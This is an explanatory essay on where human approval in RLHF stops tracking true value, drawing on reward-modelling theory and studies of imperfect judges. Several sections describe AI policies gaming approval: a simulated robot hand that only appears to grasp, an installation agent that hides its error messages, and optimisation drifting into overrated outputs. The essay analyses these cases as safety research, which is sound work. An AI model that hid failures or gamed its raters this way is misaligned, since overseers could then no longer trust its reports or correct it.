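# Where human approval stops tracking true value, and how to find those regions before an optimiser does

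## What approval, true value and unreliable regions are

Human approval is one of the main signals that developers use to train AI systems such as chatbots. People rate responses, press a thumbs-up or pick the better of two answers, and training then makes the system more likely to produce the kind of response they approved of. Approval stands in for a response's true value, which is harder to observe. True value is how good the response actually is by the standard the developer asked people to apply. The two often agree, but on some inputs approval is always too high or always too low. A set of such inputs is an unreliable region.

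Suppose a shopper asks a chatbot what a £200 coat costs after a 20% reduction and then a further 30% off the reduced price. One response sets out the sum in tidy steps, but adds the percentages to get 50% and answers £100. Another gives a terse line of arithmetic and the correct answer, £112 (£200 less 20% is £160, and £160 less 30% is £112). A rater with forty more items to get through skims both and picks the first because it seems clear and complete. Raters are often paid per example, which gives them a reason to cut corners (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Users also prefer fluent, agreeable and confidence-inducing outputs, even when those outputs lead them to rely on the system too much, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026).

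### How a verdict becomes a training signal

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a three-part system that collects preferences, trains a reward model and optimises a policy, which is the model that writes the responses.

The rater's click on the coat question leaves behind a preference pair: the request x, the winning response y⁺ and the losing response y⁻. From many such pairs the developer fits a reward model r(x, y), a network that returns a single score for a response. The usual recipe turns the difference between two scores into a probability of winning:

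P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)])

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an answer that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. Fitting adjusts the network until these probabilities match people's choices as closely as possible. The pair does not record why the rater chose one answer, so from the coat question the network could learn to give higher scores to tidy steps, to adding successive percentages, or to both.

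Reinforcement learning then draws responses from the policy, scores them with the reward model and shifts the policy toward the responses that scored well. This takes far more trials than people have time to judge, which is one reason Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) gave for training a reward model in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the model it started as, so the quantity to maximise is the average of r(x, y) minus β times the drift, where a larger β penalises drift more heavily.

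Here, an optimiser is any process that selects for higher approval. Best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the top-scoring one, shows the effect of selection most plainly because it involves no training. Suppose the policy adds the percentages in 2% of its answers to the coat question, and the reward model always scores those answers highest. A single draw is wrong 2% of the time. With the same policy and reward model, the selected answer is wrong 64% of the time when n = 50 and 98% of the time when n = 200. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, makes the general point that a reward model can be accurate on average over the comparisons people made, and optimisation can still concentrate on the regions where its error is large and positive.

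In some pipelines, another AI model gives the verdicts instead of a person, which moves the problem but doesn't remove it. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that oversight today still "bottoms out in human judgement", and they include methods that use AI feedback among those that human judgement informs.

### The judging gap and the modelling gap

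Write u for the true value of a response, h for the approval a human would give it and r for the reward model's score, all on one scale. The total error then splits in two:

r − u = (h − u) + (r − h)

h − u is the judging gap, the difference between human approval and true value. r − h is the modelling gap, the difference between the reward model and the humans it imitates. Casper and colleagues sorted the known problems of RLHF in nearly the same way, with one group for problems with human feedback and another for reward models that go wrong even when the feedback is good.

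The modelling gap exists because many different reward models fit the same set of comparisons but give different scores to responses that nobody compared. Researchers can study this gap without knowing the true value of anything. In 2023 Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimised policies against a proxy reward model and tracked a separate "gold" score, which peaked and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cautions that the gold score came from another fixed reward model standing in for human labels. The experiment is therefore good evidence about r − h but provides none about h − u.

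Closing the modelling gap completely would not reduce the judging gap. If r equals h on every input, the policy maximises h, and the whole of h − u passes into its behaviour. A more accurate reward model can even do more harm. Where most raters favour £100 for the coat, a flawless reward model also rewards £100, while a cruder one that missed the raters' habit might do less damage. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a version of this argument, saying that human raters err in regular, predictable ways, so the best predictor of their ratings also predicts their errors. The forum dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* examines his argument at length. Casper and colleagues likewise say that the reward model learns from "human approval as opposed to a ground-truth human desirability rating", and that a policy can exploit the difference.

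Measuring the judging gap requires both h and u for the same responses. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) uses question-answering and programming tasks on which a computer can determine correctness, and asks people to judge the same outputs. This gives separate figures for how often the model is right, how often people approve, how often their verdicts are wrong, and how often they approve a wrong answer (the false positive rate). The judging gap has widened if training raises approval more than it raises correctness.

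### What makes up a region

A judge reacts to everything they see, so an input has to include the request, the response and any supporting material, such as search results or a video of a robot at work. It also has to include what the judge believes about the source. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) builds on studies showing that people sometimes judge humans and AI systems differently, so labelling the source differently may change the verdict even when the words stay the same.

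Sometimes the kind of request is enough to identify an unreliable region. Leike and colleagues listed tasks whose outcomes people struggle to evaluate directly: highly technical ones such as machine code, complex ones such as a corporate network or a folded protein, and ones with delayed effects, such as releasing a new gene into an ecosystem. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) define a narrower category in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They call a task fuzzy when it has no clear evaluation criteria, and hard to supervise when human judgement of it is also "systematically flawed". Deciding whether a photograph contains a bus is fuzzy but people do it well, whereas deciding what a set of experiments implies about the safety of a future AI system is both fuzzy and hard to supervise.

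Other unreliable regions depend more on the response than on the request. A confident tone can earn a wrong answer better feedback on almost any subject. Casper and colleagues also note that raters who must select text that meets certain constraints may come to prefer evasive or insubstantial answers, and that many raters may make the same mistake.

Missing evidence creates a separate kind of unreliable region, because a careful expert would err there as readily as a hurried amateur. In an example that Casper and colleagues retell, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using feedback from people who watched two-dimensional renderings. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it, and the viewers could not tell this from a real grasp. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formally analyses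 this situation, including policies that make their performance look better than it is.

Each of these regions depends on the judge. The region in the coat example would more or less disappear if the rater had a calculator and a minute to use it, and so would the one in the robot hand example if the viewers had a second camera angle. A list of unreliable regions therefore applies only to judges of a certain kind, with certain tools and a certain amount of time, and it goes out of date as models start to produce things those judges have never seen.

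Approval might be slightly off everywhere, rather than badly off in particular regions. In the forum dialogue, one participant holds that small errors are harmless if they stay small on every input, and that the danger lies where ratings are wildly wrong. The other gives a counterexample that involves no exotic edge case. At twenty, he set out to maximise the number of pages he read per day, and he drifted into lighter books. The example still fits the regional picture reasonably well, since page count overrates one recognisable class of book and his habits moved toward that class. But it shows that a region can be large, ordinary and close to where the optimiser starts.

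### Random and systematic error

Collecting more verdicts averages out random error but not systematic error. If each rater independently has a 30% chance of approving a wrong answer through inattention, a majority of five approves it about 16% of the time, and a majority of twenty-five about 2%. But if 70% of raters approve the wrong coat answer because they share the habit of adding percentages, using more raters makes the error more likely to prevail. A majority of five approves that answer about 84% of the time, and a majority of twenty-five about 98%.

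Asking raters which of two options is better can make approval diverge from true value, even when each rater answers correctly based on what they notice. Casper and colleagues give a small example. Judges always recognise option A as worth 1. Option B is worth 10, but judges notice this on only 40% of examples and see 0 on the rest. B's average recognised value is 4, yet A wins 60% of the comparisons, and collecting more comparisons won't correct this.

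This matters in practice because, as Casper and colleagues observe, current techniques model differences among raters as noise. In its *Cognitive Science* research agenda, AISI lists sources of error that do not behave like noise, such as limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. AISI also asks whether pooling raters, weighting them by confidence or letting them discuss their choices would help. Pooling can help with systematic error only when the raters err differently, so twenty-five people with the same habit are little more useful than one. A developer needs independent evidence about true value, with errors that differ from those of approval.

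### Stand-ins for true value

Nobody observes true value directly, so every study of unreliable regions compares approval with a substitute. A study will miss any region where the substitute is wrong in the same way as approval.

Reference answers are the cleanest substitute for true value. Shi and colleagues reviewed more than forty candidate benchmarks and kept only those with labels at least 90% accurate and backed by experts or curated answer keys. A key that is 90% accurate is still wrong on one item in ten, and a rater who disagrees with it on those items may be right. Shi and colleagues also chose tasks on which models still made many mistakes, which suits their purpose but makes the collection unrepresentative of ordinary use. A larger limitation is that reference answers exist mainly for questions somebody has already settled. They are scarcest for fuzzy, hard-to-supervise tasks,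 where there is most reason to expect approval to stop tracking true value.

Bowkis and colleagues propose using tasks that a specialist finds easy to judge and a layperson finds hard, and treating the specialist's verdict as the truth. This exposes errors that lay raters make, but not errors that specialists share. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, without good evidence. A cheaper variant replaces the expert with a stronger AI judge, which *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes as common practice because true response quality is rarely observable. If the stronger judge learned from similar human verdicts, it may well make the same errors.

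Later outcomes, such as whether a bridge stands, depend much less on anyone's opinion. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI research agents on problems that people solved after the agents' training data ends, so that the answers are known but the agents have not seen them. However, outcomes arrive late and depend partly on luck, so good advice sometimes turns out badly. For the most serious risks, they may arrive too late to be useful. If reviewers wrongly judge an AI system safe, the error may come to light only after its release.

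For matters such as comfort, taste or life advice, the natural standard is what the person would endorse on reflection, with time and the relevant facts, but it is hard to decide which reflection counts. The forum dialogue cites happiness research in which people's reports during an activity match poorly with what they predicted beforehand and what they remember afterwards. One participant describes a theme park visit where queues took up 95% of the day and perhaps 30% of the memory. A rating given at the gate and one given a month later would both be sincere, and there is no independent standard for choosing between them.

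### Can people be wrong about value at all?

That last difficulty leads to a dispute about whether approval can have systematic errors at all. One position is that people are by definition the source of information about human values. If nobody would endorse an AI system's action even under the best conditions for judging it, then the action does not accord with human values, even if a theory implies that it does. Researchers who take this view still accept that a rater short of time or expertise can misjudge what their own values imply in a given case. They recommend better conditions for judging, such as deliberation, carefully chosen judges and AI assistance that counters known biases.

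Critics accept that human values come from people, but object to describing people's answers as more or less accurate, because that implies a fixed quantity for the answers to measure. People's answers change with the context, the framing of an argument and the order in which they read things, and some people reject their own answer on reflection. It is also not obvious that slow deliberation should overrule a snap judgement, which may express something the person cares about. On this view, the aim should be a notion of human values that is robust to inconsistency, rather than more accurate raters. A fair reply is that someone would still have to check that an AI system had learned such a notion, and that check would need human input too.

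Two further arguments count against defining value as approval. *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that a preference ranking only records which output a person clicked in a certain context, and that no amount of modelling turns that record into a standard of what is good. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, consider the more radical possibility that people might be mistaken even about what they endorse after careful thought. Evolutionary debunking arguments raise this possibility by using the evolutionary origins of human values to question whether those values are justified.

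This dispute affects the search for unreliable regions less than one might fear. Nobody who sees the coat arithmetic redone still endorses £100, and the viewers of the robot hand would withdraw their verdict if they saw the second camera angle. Both camps agree that the approval was mistaken wherever the judge would retract it after seeing the facts. The dispute does matter for moral questions and matters of taste, where two people may disagree without either being wrong. In those areas, a gap between one group's approval and another's is weak evidence of an unreliable region.

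### The open question

In 2018 Leike and colleagues based their research programme on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it, though they acknowledged exceptions such as yes-or-no questions. They also wanted to find loopholes before training exploited them, by building agents that search for weaknesses in the reward model and showing the results to the user. This repairs the modelling gap, but it repairs the judging gap only if the user recognises the failure. Casper and colleagues later pointed out that developers usually test reward models against human approval, which is also the training signal, so the test and the training tend to fail together.

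The current framing comes largely from AISI and centres on the human judge. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) names five weak points in how people supervise AI: their judgement is biased and shifts with context, they disagree about values, they can attend to only so much material, they reason poorly about what would have happened otherwise, and they cannot verify work beyond their expertise. AISI's agenda sets out to "map and mitigate" such limits. It assumes that outputs have a quality someone could in theory know, even if no rater can see it at the time.

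Mapping unreliable regions raises two problems that call for different evidence. The first is to establish which regions are unreliable, for which judges, and by how much. This requires both approval and an independent check on the same inputs. The second is to find those regions before an optimiser moves the policy into them. At that stage a developer has plenty of approval data but few independent checks, and there are proofs that approval data alone cannot always reveal where approval is wrong.

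## What theory says about finding errors from approval alone

Suppose that on some kind of request, raters compare response A with response B and choose A 60% of the time. A may be better, with raters judging correctly 60% of the time, or B may be better, with something about A misleading them 60% of the time. Both cases produce the same 60:40 split, so a developer can't tell from the comparisons alone which one is true. Ten million comparisons would give a more precise estimate of the 60% figure than a hundred would, but they still wouldn't show which response is better.

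Evidence should shift a developer's belief according to how much more probable it is in one world than in the other. Here every possible set of comparisons is equally probable in both worlds, so a developer who starts out 70% sure that A is better stays 70% sure. This is true whatever share of raters prefers A, because there is always one world in which those raters are right and another in which they are wrong.

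Now add an expert who picks the better response 80% of the time on requests of this kind, with errors that are independent across checks. The expert will mostly choose A in the first world and B in the second. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the chance that an average strays far from its expected value, caps the probability that the majority of T checks is wrong at exp(−2T × 0.3²), where 0.3 is the expert's margin over a coin flip. With 26 checks, that is 0.9%. The bound is loose, and an exact calculation shows that 13 checks are enough to bring the probability of error below 1%.

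The developer could also conclude that A is better, without extra work, by assuming that raters do better than chance on requests of this kind. But the comparisons cannot confirm that assumption, since it is the point in dispute.

### Separating what people want from how they go wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give a much more general version of this problem. They treat a person's behaviour as the product of two hidden parts: a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, at least one planner connects the two, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce that behaviour regardless. Behaviour alone therefore cannot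 rule out any reward function. More data would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

Perhaps the rater who approved £100 for the coat wants correct sums, and tidy steps fooled them. Perhaps they want tidy steps and made no mistake. Or perhaps they want wrong answers, try to avoid them, and failed this time. The last explanation is silly, and the natural response is to prefer simpler explanations and hope that this rules out the silly ones.

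Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations of a person's behaviour isn't enough to identify their values. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Each explanation pairs a reward function R, which represents the person's values, with a planner p, which turns those values into actions. One short instruction (run p on R) recovers the behaviour from the pair, so no pair can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour. Several absurd pairs are almost that short. One combines a planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero for everything. Another combines a planner that always chooses the highest immediate reward with a reward for doing exactly what the person did. A realistic pair is longer because it has to describe the person's values and biases separately. Reversing both the values and the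 planner of a realistic pair also gives the same behaviour at almost no extra length, so simplicity gives hardly any reason to prefer the right values to their exact opposite.

This part of the argument is less rigorous than the first, because program length depends on the programming language, and somebody could design a language in which the realistic pair takes a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this, call their results semi-formal and restrict them to "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has precisely defined.

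Their remedy is to add what they call normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about the reward or the planner that no observation could establish. People seem to make such assumptions already, since they often agree about when somebody else is being irrational. One such assumption is that approval was mistaken if the judge would retract it after seeing the facts. This sensibly treats the later verdict as better evidence of what the judge wants than the earlier one, but an observer could not deduce it from the two verdicts alone.

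### Corrupted reward and a second point of view

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent whose reward signal may be wrong in some situations, or states. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, but the agent sees it only after a corruption function has altered it, and this function can alter the reward differently in each state. In one example, the shower shorts out a household robot's reward sensor, which then gives the highest possible reading for as long as the robot stays in the shower.

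They prove that without further assumptions the robot cannot work out whether it should be in the shower. For any world, they construct a mirror world in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r, and adjust the corruption so that the robot sees the same readings in both. The robot therefore behaves identically in the two worlds. Its true rewards in them add up to 1 at every step, so doing better in one means doing worse in the other. A policy's worst-case regret is the most true reward it could lose compared with an agent that knew which world it was in. Even the best policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. Armstrong and Mindermann use the same bound to show how much an agent could lose by acting on the wrong account of human preferences.

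The proof allows every conceivable kind of corruption, so Everitt and colleagues repeat the exercise with assumptions that favour the agent. The agent can move freely and stay where it likes, many states have high true reward, and the agent knows that only a few states are corrupt. In some worlds with just two corrupt states, an agent that maximises observed reward still does badly, and so does a more careful one that uses observed reward only as evidence about the true reward. With 100 states that might be corrupt, the average loss can reach 0.99 per step out of a possible 1.

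The agent learns about a state only while it is in that state, so if the shower gives a falsely high reading, no reading from anywhere else contradicts it. Everitt and colleagues' solution is to let the agent receive information about one state while it is in another. In their small example, there are two states, each worth 0 or 1, and at most one is corrupt. An ordinary agent reads 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, so the true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. If each state instead gives readings for both, and both sets of readings are 0 and 1, the agent can be certain that those are the true rewards, because any other answer would require both states to be corrupt.

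If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it either from a state that designers have made safe or from more than 2q states. In the second case, at most q of the observations can be wrong, so the majority is right.

How far this argument applies to human raters depends on where their errors come from. It works when the error depends on the judge's viewpoint, as with the simulated robot hand. It does not work for the coat sum, because raters who add successive percentages will do so wherever they see the question. Everitt and colleagues likewise consider their assumption natural for faulty sensors, but say that misjudgements by human evaluators probably call for different assumptions.

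They also consider weakening the optimiser instead of finding the errors, by having the agent choose at random among high-scoring states rather than always pick the top one. This helps when good states far outnumber corrupt ones that look good, so it also relies on an assumption about the errors, though a less detailed one.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

Approval can stop tracking true value even when the judge is unbiased and careful. Lang and colleagues study a judge with fixed values who gives unlimited comparisons and tends to choose whichever option has the higher expected value. The judge's only handicap is that they see just part of what the AI system did and must guess the rest from their own beliefs. Their approval is then the average true value of everything they think might have happened, weighted by how likely each possibility seems to them. Standard reinforcement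 learning from human feedback treats that average as the true value.

The main example is an agent that installs software while a rater reads the log. The agent can suppress error messages, so a log that doesn't mention the installation could mean that the agent skipped it or hid a failure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the installation works half the time and is then worth 6. A visible failure is worth −4, a hidden one is worth −6 because the user doesn't know about it, and skipping the installation is worth 0. A rater who sees no mention of the installation thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the agent skipped it.

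| What the agent does | Average true value | Average approval |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows any errors | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides any errors | 0 | 2.7 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.6 |

An optimiser that follows approval hides the errors. With these numbers, it would do so for any rater who puts the chance of a hidden failure below two thirds. In Lang and colleagues' simulations of this example, the agent switched between hiding and showing errors exactly where they had calculated it would.

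The general result rests on a piece of bookkeeping. Call the amount by which approval exceeds true value overestimation, and the amount by which it falls short underestimation. For any policy:

average approval − average true value = average overestimation − average underestimation

Moving from the policy with the highest true value to the one with the highest approval raises approval and lowers true value, if the two policies differ, so the left-hand side grows. Overestimation must therefore rise, or underestimation must fall, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first outcome deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. Their theorem requires that what happened fully determines what the judge sees, that the truly best policy is not among the most approved ones, and that the most approved policy is not truly best. It does not require the AI system to intend to deceive anyone.

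Overjustification is the less familiar of the two. Suppose that a successful installation normally leaves no trace in the log, and the rater suspects that an agent with a blank log did nothing. The agent can prove that it did the work by printing a long, detailed log, which informs the rater but leaves them worse off because they would rather not read it.

The judge's limited view does no harm if the judge knows exactly which policy the agent is following and reasons perfectly. Their approval would then be right on average even if they saw nothing, because they could calculate the policy's expected value. Lang and colleagues regard this as unrealistic, and in practice training also changes the policy the judge would need to know. The rater's 10% suspicion may have been accurate for the agent at the start of training, but it is far too low once training has taught the agent to hide every failure.

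Lang and colleagues work out how far a developer could correct for the judge's beliefs if the developer knew them exactly and had unlimited comparisons. The developer could recover the true values except for any change to them that cancels out in every average the judge forms, which Lang and colleagues call the ambiguity. In the installation example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to suppress errors, so the developer can learn only a weighted average of the two outcomes' values from the judge's choices. A value function with a huge bonus for one outcome and a matching penalty for the other would lead to the same choices, and an agent trained on it might still hide errors. In the example with the detailed log, no ambiguity remains and the developer can recover the true values.

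Lang and colleagues tested the correction on four versions of these examples, using a simulated judge whose beliefs they knew. The standard method missed the best policy in all four. The corrected method found it in three, but they attributed one of those successes to luck because some ambiguity remained. This is a proof of concept with a handful of possible actions, and no developer knows a real rater's beliefs as well as they knew the simulated judge's.

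### Modelling what the judge believes

People don't hold a probability for every sequence of events an AI system might have gone through, so a developer could hardly write such beliefs down. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) suggest describing beliefs in terms of features instead, such as whether an answer is correct. The true value of an outcome is a weighted sum of the strengths of its features, where each weight is how much the judge cares about that feature. Approval is the same sum, calculated from the strengths the judge believes the features have.

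The coat question shows how this could work. Suppose a judge cares only about correctness, with weight c, and tidiness, with weight t, and the developer knows that this judge mistakes tidiness for correctness on hard sums. The judge gives 5 to the tidy but wrong coat answer and 4 to an untidy but right answer to an easy sum. The developer can then infer that c + t = 5 and c = 4, so t = 1. Although the judge gave the tidy wrong answer the highest mark, it is worth only 1, while an untidy right answer to the coat question would be worth 4.

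If the developer instead thinks that the judge spotted the mistake, the first rating means t = 5, so the wrong answer is worth 5 to this judge, more than the right one. Both readings fit the two ratings perfectly but rank the answers in opposite orders.

A third rating might help. The second reading predicts that the judge will give a 4 to the untidy right answer on the coat question, so a 0 would be evidence against it. Approval data can therefore count against some accounts of how a judge errs, but it does so here only because the developer assumes that the judge cares about the same two things, to the same degree, on hard and easy questions.

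Lang and Forré show that the feedback determines the values completely if the developer can reproduce the true features of every possible outcome by adding and subtracting the features that the judge believes are present in the cases they see. In the coat example, the judge's beliefs about the tidy wrong answer (correct and tidy) and the easy right answer (correct but untidy) are sufficient. With the first case alone, the developer would know only that c + t = 5. The easy sum is especially helpful because the judge's beliefs about it are accurate. This gives some support to collecting feedback on cases people can judge well and using it to interpret cases they can't.

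All this assumes the developer has a model of the judge, but Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody has even a list of the features people use. They also point out that some models of the judge would be useless. A model with a single feature called "goodness" fits any feedback, but the developer would already have to know how good everything is to specify it. They propose using a broader model that can represent every combination of values and feedback the true model allows. If feedback is rich enough to determine the values under the broader model, the developer can use that model in place of the true one. They suggest building it from the internal features of a large AI model, which is so far only a proposal. A broader model will often have more unknown weights, and the developer then needs more varied feedback to determine them.

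### How wrong can the model of the judge be?

Any real model of a judge will contain mistakes, so it matters whether small mistakes have small effects. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines this for learning from demonstrations, where the developer infers what someone wants from their actions rather than their ratings.

Hong and colleagues first prove a discouraging result for actions that vary continuously, as in steering. For any set of demonstrations and any assumed model of the person, they construct a person who differs from the model by as little as one likes, but for whom the inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible. However, the construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions that appear in the data. They doubt that this would happen in practice, and that seems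 right for ordinary human biases. It is less reassuring when an optimiser searches for a judge's weak spots, though their theorem does not cover that case.

Their second result bounds the damage. It requires a smoothness condition, which roughly means that an option that loses favour as some reward parameter rises does not regain it as the parameter rises further. Under that condition:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person and the model

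Divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and c (unrelated to the weight above) measures how sharply the person's choices depend on the reward. Hong and colleagues tested the idea in simple grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game, using simulated biases and data from real people. In these tests, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward. Lang and colleagues prove something similar for the judge with a limited view: if no ambiguity remains, small errors in the modelled beliefs cause only small errors in the values.

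These results are less reassuring about unreliable regions than they look. Both assume that a developer with the right model could recover the right reward, so neither addresses the problem of the two worlds. Hong and colleagues also measure the divergence at the person's true reward, so a developer who doesn't know that reward can't calculate the divergence.

A small error in the assumed model of the raters can also reverse a verdict. In the earlier example, raters choose A 60% of the time. Under the standard formula that turns a difference in value into a probability of winning, A is better by 0.41 if the raters are reliable, and B is better by 0.41 if they are systematically reversed. If the developer assumes they are reliable when they are actually reversed, the divergence between the real and assumed raters is only 0.08. The squared error in the inferred difference is 0.66, within the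 0.68 that the bound allows if the difference must lie between the two candidate values. So the reversed raters meet the smoothness condition and the bound holds, but the developer still picks the worse response. Such a bound keeps two responses in the right order only when the difference between them is larger than the error it allows.

### Would it be enough to know where approval fails?

A more modest goal is to know where the judge is unreliable without knowing how it errs. In *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a mainly theoretical paper with a few small illustrative experiments, Gaikwad (2025) tries to show that this knowledge would be enough and to calculate how much data it would save.

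In Gaikwad's model, a share α of requests forms the unreliable region. Outside it, both options are equally good and raters in effect toss a coin. Inside it, one option is better, and raters have a bias of strength ε. A developer draws requests at random, collects comparisons and has to work out which of two possible worlds is the real one. The paper's central claims are these:

- From n comparisons, no method can push the chance of choosing the wrong world below ½ × exp(−8αnε²) in both worlds.
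- With an oracle that flags whether a request is in the region, a number of queries on the order of 1/(αε²) is enough. The developer looks only at flagged requests and follows the majority.

The second claim fails for the worlds as Gaikwad defines them. In the version of 15 September 2025, the newest one listed in a copy of the paper's record saved that December, A is better in one world and raters choose it with probability ½ + ε. In the other world B is better, but raters choose it with probability only ½ − ε, so they again choose A with probability ½ + ε. With ε = 0.1, this is the 60:40 example. The comparisons are identical in the two worlds, so the developer errs at least half the time in at least one of them, however large n is. The first bound is therefore much too weak. The majority among flagged requests also favours A in both worlds, so following it gives the wrong answer in the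 world where B is better.

An earlier version has a different flaw. In it, Gaikwad has raters choose the better option with probability ½ − ε in both worlds. The comparisons now differ between the worlds, but the majority always prefers the worse option, so a developer who follows flagged majorities is wrong every time. A developer who knew that raters were reversed could take the minority's choice instead, but a flag does not reveal the direction of the error.

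A flag would reduce the number of comparisons needed if the comparisons did differ between the worlds and the developer knew how to read them. Suppose the region holds 1% of requests, ε is 0.1, and the developer wants at most a 1% chance of error. By the first bound, any method without the flag needs at least about 4,900 randomly drawn comparisons. With the flag, about 230 comparisons inside the region are enough by Hoeffding's inequality, but the developer has to draw about 23,000 requests to find that many. The 4,900 and the 23,000 both grow in proportion to 1/(αε²), where α is the region's share of requests.

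The error in the first bound shrinks exponentially as comparisons accumulate, so cutting the allowed error from 1% to 0.1% raises the minimum only from about 4,900 comparisons to about 7,800. The flag therefore does not overcome an exponential barrier, contrary to the claim in Gaikwad's abstract.

The flag reduces the labelling needed, since raters have to look at only 230 of the 23,000 requests. A developer who had no flag and pooled every comparison would be looking for a shift of a tenth of a percentage point in the overall split, and by the same inequality would need about 2.3 million labels. Other methods could need fewer, for example asking many raters about the same request to find where the votes are lopsided. But lopsided votes wouldn't show that the raters are wrong, because raters also lean one way when they are right.

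One smaller result in the earlier version holds up. Gaikwad notes that an oracle adds nothing if it uses only the feedback the developer already has. In the two-worlds example, raters split 60:40 whether they are right or wrong, so a flag based on their level of disagreement would be the same in both cases. A useful flag needs either outside information or an assumption about what disagreement means. Whether practical signals such as stated confidence meet this requirement is an empirical question.

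### What a method has to add

A method for finding regions where approval is unreliable therefore needs an independent check on true value, an assumption about how judges err, or some of each. The theory also shows what would make either good enough.

A check needs to be accurate inside the region where raters go wrong. Suppose an expert is right 83% of the time on ordinary requests but only 30% of the time on the 5% of requests in that region. The expert's overall accuracy is still about 80%, yet 26 checks inside the region would very probably produce a majority for the wrong answer, and more checks would make this more likely. The developer can't rule this out by measuring the expert's overall accuracy on known answers. They need known answers from the region itself, or a reason to think that whatever misleads the raters does not mislead the check. For example, a bug that raters miss when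 reading a program may show up when the program is run.

Assumptions take less work but can fail without warning. A developer might assume that raters beat chance on a certain kind of request, that a second camera angle shows whatever the first one hid, or that people want the same things on hard questions as on easy ones. Each assumption is plausible in some cases, and a few independent checks can test it there. The risk comes from extending it to requests or responses that nobody has checked. Optimisation increases that risk because it moves the policy toward responses unlike those used to test the assumption.

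Each region needs only a modest number of checks, but there are many possible regions. Checking a thousand candidate regions with 26 expert verdicts each takes 26,000 verdicts, and an error rate of 1% per region would still leave about ten of them misclassified. With 64 verdicts each, or 64,000 in total, the chance of misclassifying any region falls below 1%. Dividing the same area into larger regions would require fewer verdicts, but a large region can contain a small one where raters err the other way, and the majority result from a random sample of checks would not reveal it. A developer with a limited budget therefore needs some idea of where to look first.

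These theorems are mostly about what could go wrong in the worst case. They don't establish how often raters are in the bad world rather than the good one. A developer can find that out only by comparing approval with known answers on real tasks.

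## What happens when models are trained against imperfect judges

Training changes which outputs a policy produces, so an unreliable region that is barely visible at the start can take over by the end. Suppose 1% of a policy's outputs lie in such a region. Their true value is 1 unit lower than that of the other outputs, but approval for them is 3 units higher. Now let an optimiser reweight all outputs in proportion to exp(λ × approval), where λ measures how hard it optimises. The region's share becomes

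0.01 × e^(3λ) / (0.01 × e^(3λ) + 0.99)

The averages below are measured from the level of the other outputs.

| λ | Region's share | Average approval | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | +0.03 | −0.01 |
| 1 | 17% | +0.51 | −0.17 |
| 2 | 80% | +2.41 | −0.80 |
| 3 | 99% | +2.96 | −0.99 |

This weighting comes from the usual training objective, which subtracts a penalty of β times drift. If the developer measures drift by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, each output's probability under the best policy is its original probability times exp(approval / β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. So λ is 1/β, and halving β doubles λ.

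If the gap in approval were 2 units instead of 3, the shares would be 7%, 36% and 80%, so a smaller error delays the takeover but doesn't prevent it.

Checking a random sample of outputs before training can miss the region. If the region holds 1% of outputs, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none from it, and it takes a sample of about 300 to bring that chance down to 5%. The developer also needs an independent check that recognises the bad outputs in the sample. If the region held only 0.1% of outputs, the sample would have to be ten times as large, while an increase of only 0.77 in λ would be enough to give the region the same share.

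### When more optimisation lowers true value

Gaikwad states a general rule for this kind of weighting. It is a standard identity, and the flaws in the paper's claims about oracles do not affect it. For any property f of an output,

rate of change of average f as λ rises = covariance of f and approval

where the covariance is taken over the outputs the policy currently produces. If f is 1 inside the region and 0 outside it, the rule says that the region grows for as long as approval inside it is higher on average than approval outside it. If f is true value, the rule says that true value falls whenever the outputs with more approval tend to be the worse ones.

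Whether optimisation makes an output more common depends on its approval relative to the policy's other outputs, not on the size of the raters' error. If raters badly overrate a nonsensical answer but still approve of it less than the average output, optimisation will make it rarer. Optimisation can also make good answers rarer when raters underrate them. This loss is harder to notice because there is no bad output to find.

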